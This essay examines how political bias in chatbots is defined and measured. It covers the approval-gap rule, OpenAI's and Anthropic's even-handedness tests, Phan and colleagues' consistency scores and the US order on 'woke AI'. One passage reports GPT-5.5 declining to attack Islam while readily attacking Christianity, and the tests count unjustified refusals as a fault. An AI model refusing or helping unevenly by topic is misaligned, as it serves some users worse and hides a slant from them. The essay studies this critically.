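The developer first discards any answer that is less popular with both sides than some other answer. This rules out declining, which has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval rates but is less popular with both sides than giving both cases equally. The developer then picks the answer with the smallest gap among the four that remain, which is the one that gives both cases equally. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval rates, the rule minimizes |s₁ − s₂| among the remaining answers.

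Stray and colleagues found that this can work in practice. For each question, they had GPT 5.4 write a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. These answers met the definition more often than any other kind. The two sides' approval differed by less than 5% on average, and each side's approval was less than 10% lower than for answers that took its side. A company could therefore make its chatbot much fairer without annoying many partisans. But people approved less when the question was emotionally or politically charged, which may be when users most want the chatbot to agree with them.

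The definition contains the value judgment that each side's approval matters equally, regardless of how many people are on it or how good their arguments are. In the table, the second answer has a higher average approval than the winner (72% against 69%) but loses because its approval is less equal across sides. Someone who mainly wanted to please as many people as possible would choose differently.

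Someone also has to decide who counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people, and thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. In the United States of 1850, a survey of voters about slavery would have given slaveholders as much say as abolitionists and left out the slaves. Stray replies that the method respects people equally without treating their opinions as equally good. He also accepts that fairness may require more than neutrality when one side has much more power. This exception is sensible, but the developer has to make a political decision about when it applies.

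Some questions may have no answer that many people on both sides can accept. Stray gives the example of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. He thinks even the best answer might get only 20% approval from each side.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal one to a charged conservative one. A neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, for example, while a charged one asks why the military isn't stopping an invasion. GPT-5 then grades the answers for five faults:

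- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political anger
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. The models were least neutral when answering charged liberal questions.

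OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That share is small partly because most people ask about other things, like recipes or code. If one response in 100 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

In its definition, OpenAI assumes that a chatbot shouldn't have political opinions of its own and requires balance only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints". OpenAI therefore has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. It can reasonably do this for the shape of the earth, but it is much harder for a question like whether a 17-year-old has a duty to obey their parents, where people disagree about which views are legitimate.

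Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for a Democratic health policy and one for a Republican policy. A Claude model checks whether both replies are equally thorough and helpful. In November 2025, Anthropic reported these scores for even-handedness:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
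| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude has improved since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The newer model was more even-handed when people asked for funny political stories or for help convincing someone. It also refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1%.

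Having Claude grade Claude is awkward, so Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of individual judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

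Anthropic's test rests on the value judgment that both sides deserve equally good help. This works well for essays and jokes. But the test also measures whether the evidence in the replies is similarly strong, and some of its prompts are requests for research that supports a position. If one side has 50 good studies and the other has two weak ones, an honest chatbot will give unequal replies and may lose points for it. Hagendorff's worry about neutrality is most convincing in cases like this.

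Anthropic also trains Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. The head of LessWrong rejected nearly the same rule for the forum's administrators. The rule makes more sense for a chatbot, which talks to far more people than any administrator and has no vote. But under it, users can't tell from a single answer whether the model has a political lean they should allow for.

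### When the tests disagree

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, think such tests miss bias in how a model words its replies. They wrote matching requests about 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism. GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when they asked it to attack Christianity, but when they asked it to attack Islam, it declined and offered to criticize specific doctrines and practices instead. Either reply might look reasonable alone, so a user who saw only one would have trouble noticing that the model treated the two religions differently.

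They scored the models on "sentiment consistency", which measures whether the tone and framing match across each pair, and "helpfulness consistency", which measures how directly a model helps. They also ran Anthropic's test on some of the same models:

| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
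| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after their training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

GPT-5.5 looks nearly neutral on one test and badly biased on another. The two tests' percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tests use different scales and define a serious fault differently. But a company that wants to call its model neutral, or a critic who wants to call it biased, could still cite whichever result supports that claim.

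The last row shows the open model that Phan and colleagues trained. For each topic, they had Gemini write one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, then rewarded the model for answers halfway between the two. They also rewarded it for being helpful, because otherwise it could have become consistent by hedging everything. The method clearly worked by their own measures, and the model also did well on Anthropic's test, which they hadn't used for training.

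The value judgment here is that the fair answer lies in the middle. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily what most people think, and that the model will inherit any slant in the two answers used to define that midpoint. Their test also depends on which topics they treat as counterparts. Someone could argue that Christianity and Islam aren't equivalent in the United States, where Christianity is the majority religion and Muslims are a small minority. Someone else could reply that a religion's size is no reason to protect it from criticism. People who disagree about this will also disagree about whether GPT-5.5's two replies were biased.

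### The order against "woke" AI

In July 2025 the White House ordered government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. The order was part of the Trump administration's campaign against what it called "woke AI", and it gave the companies a financial interest in how neutrality was defined. In October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply.

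Companies had begun to respond to complaints about left-leaning models before the order. Hagendorff quotes Meta's announcement, which said that leading models "historically have leaned left" and that Meta wanted to remove bias from Llama. He also describes xAI's effort to position Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests within five weeks of each other in the fall of 2025, and Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's test to the administration's campaign. The order may have encouraged Anthropic to publicize its work, but the work predates the order, since the company had been reporting political bias results for its models since February 2025.

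The results for Llama 4 show how hard such an order would be to enforce. It was the least left-leaning of the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested on the Political Compass Test, a well-known online quiz. But it also had the lowest score for even-handedness in Anthropic's first comparison, and readers surveyed by Stray and colleagues still judged its ordinary answers to lean liberal. An official could cite the quiz to justify buying it, or either of the other results to justify rejecting it.

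An order like this also gives the government a say in how chatbots discuss politics, including the government's own policies. Officials have a legitimate interest in what they buy, such as ensuring that a tax office chatbot doesn't campaign for a party. But an administration can choose a test of neutrality that suits it, and the next administration can choose a different one.

Companies also let some customers choose a model's political stance. Anthropic's even-handedness standards apply on its own platforms, but businesses that build products on Claude don't have to follow them and can configure the model to reflect their own views, within the company's usage policy. A political magazine could presumably offer its readers a chatbot that shares its opinions. This freedom is reasonable, but it means a good score for even-handedness doesn't guarantee neutral answers from every product that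 uses Claude.

Most of these tests also concern American politics. Stray describes research in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. A test that compares Democrats with Republicans wouldn't detect this, and an American order about neutrality doesn't help a developer decide what the answer should be.
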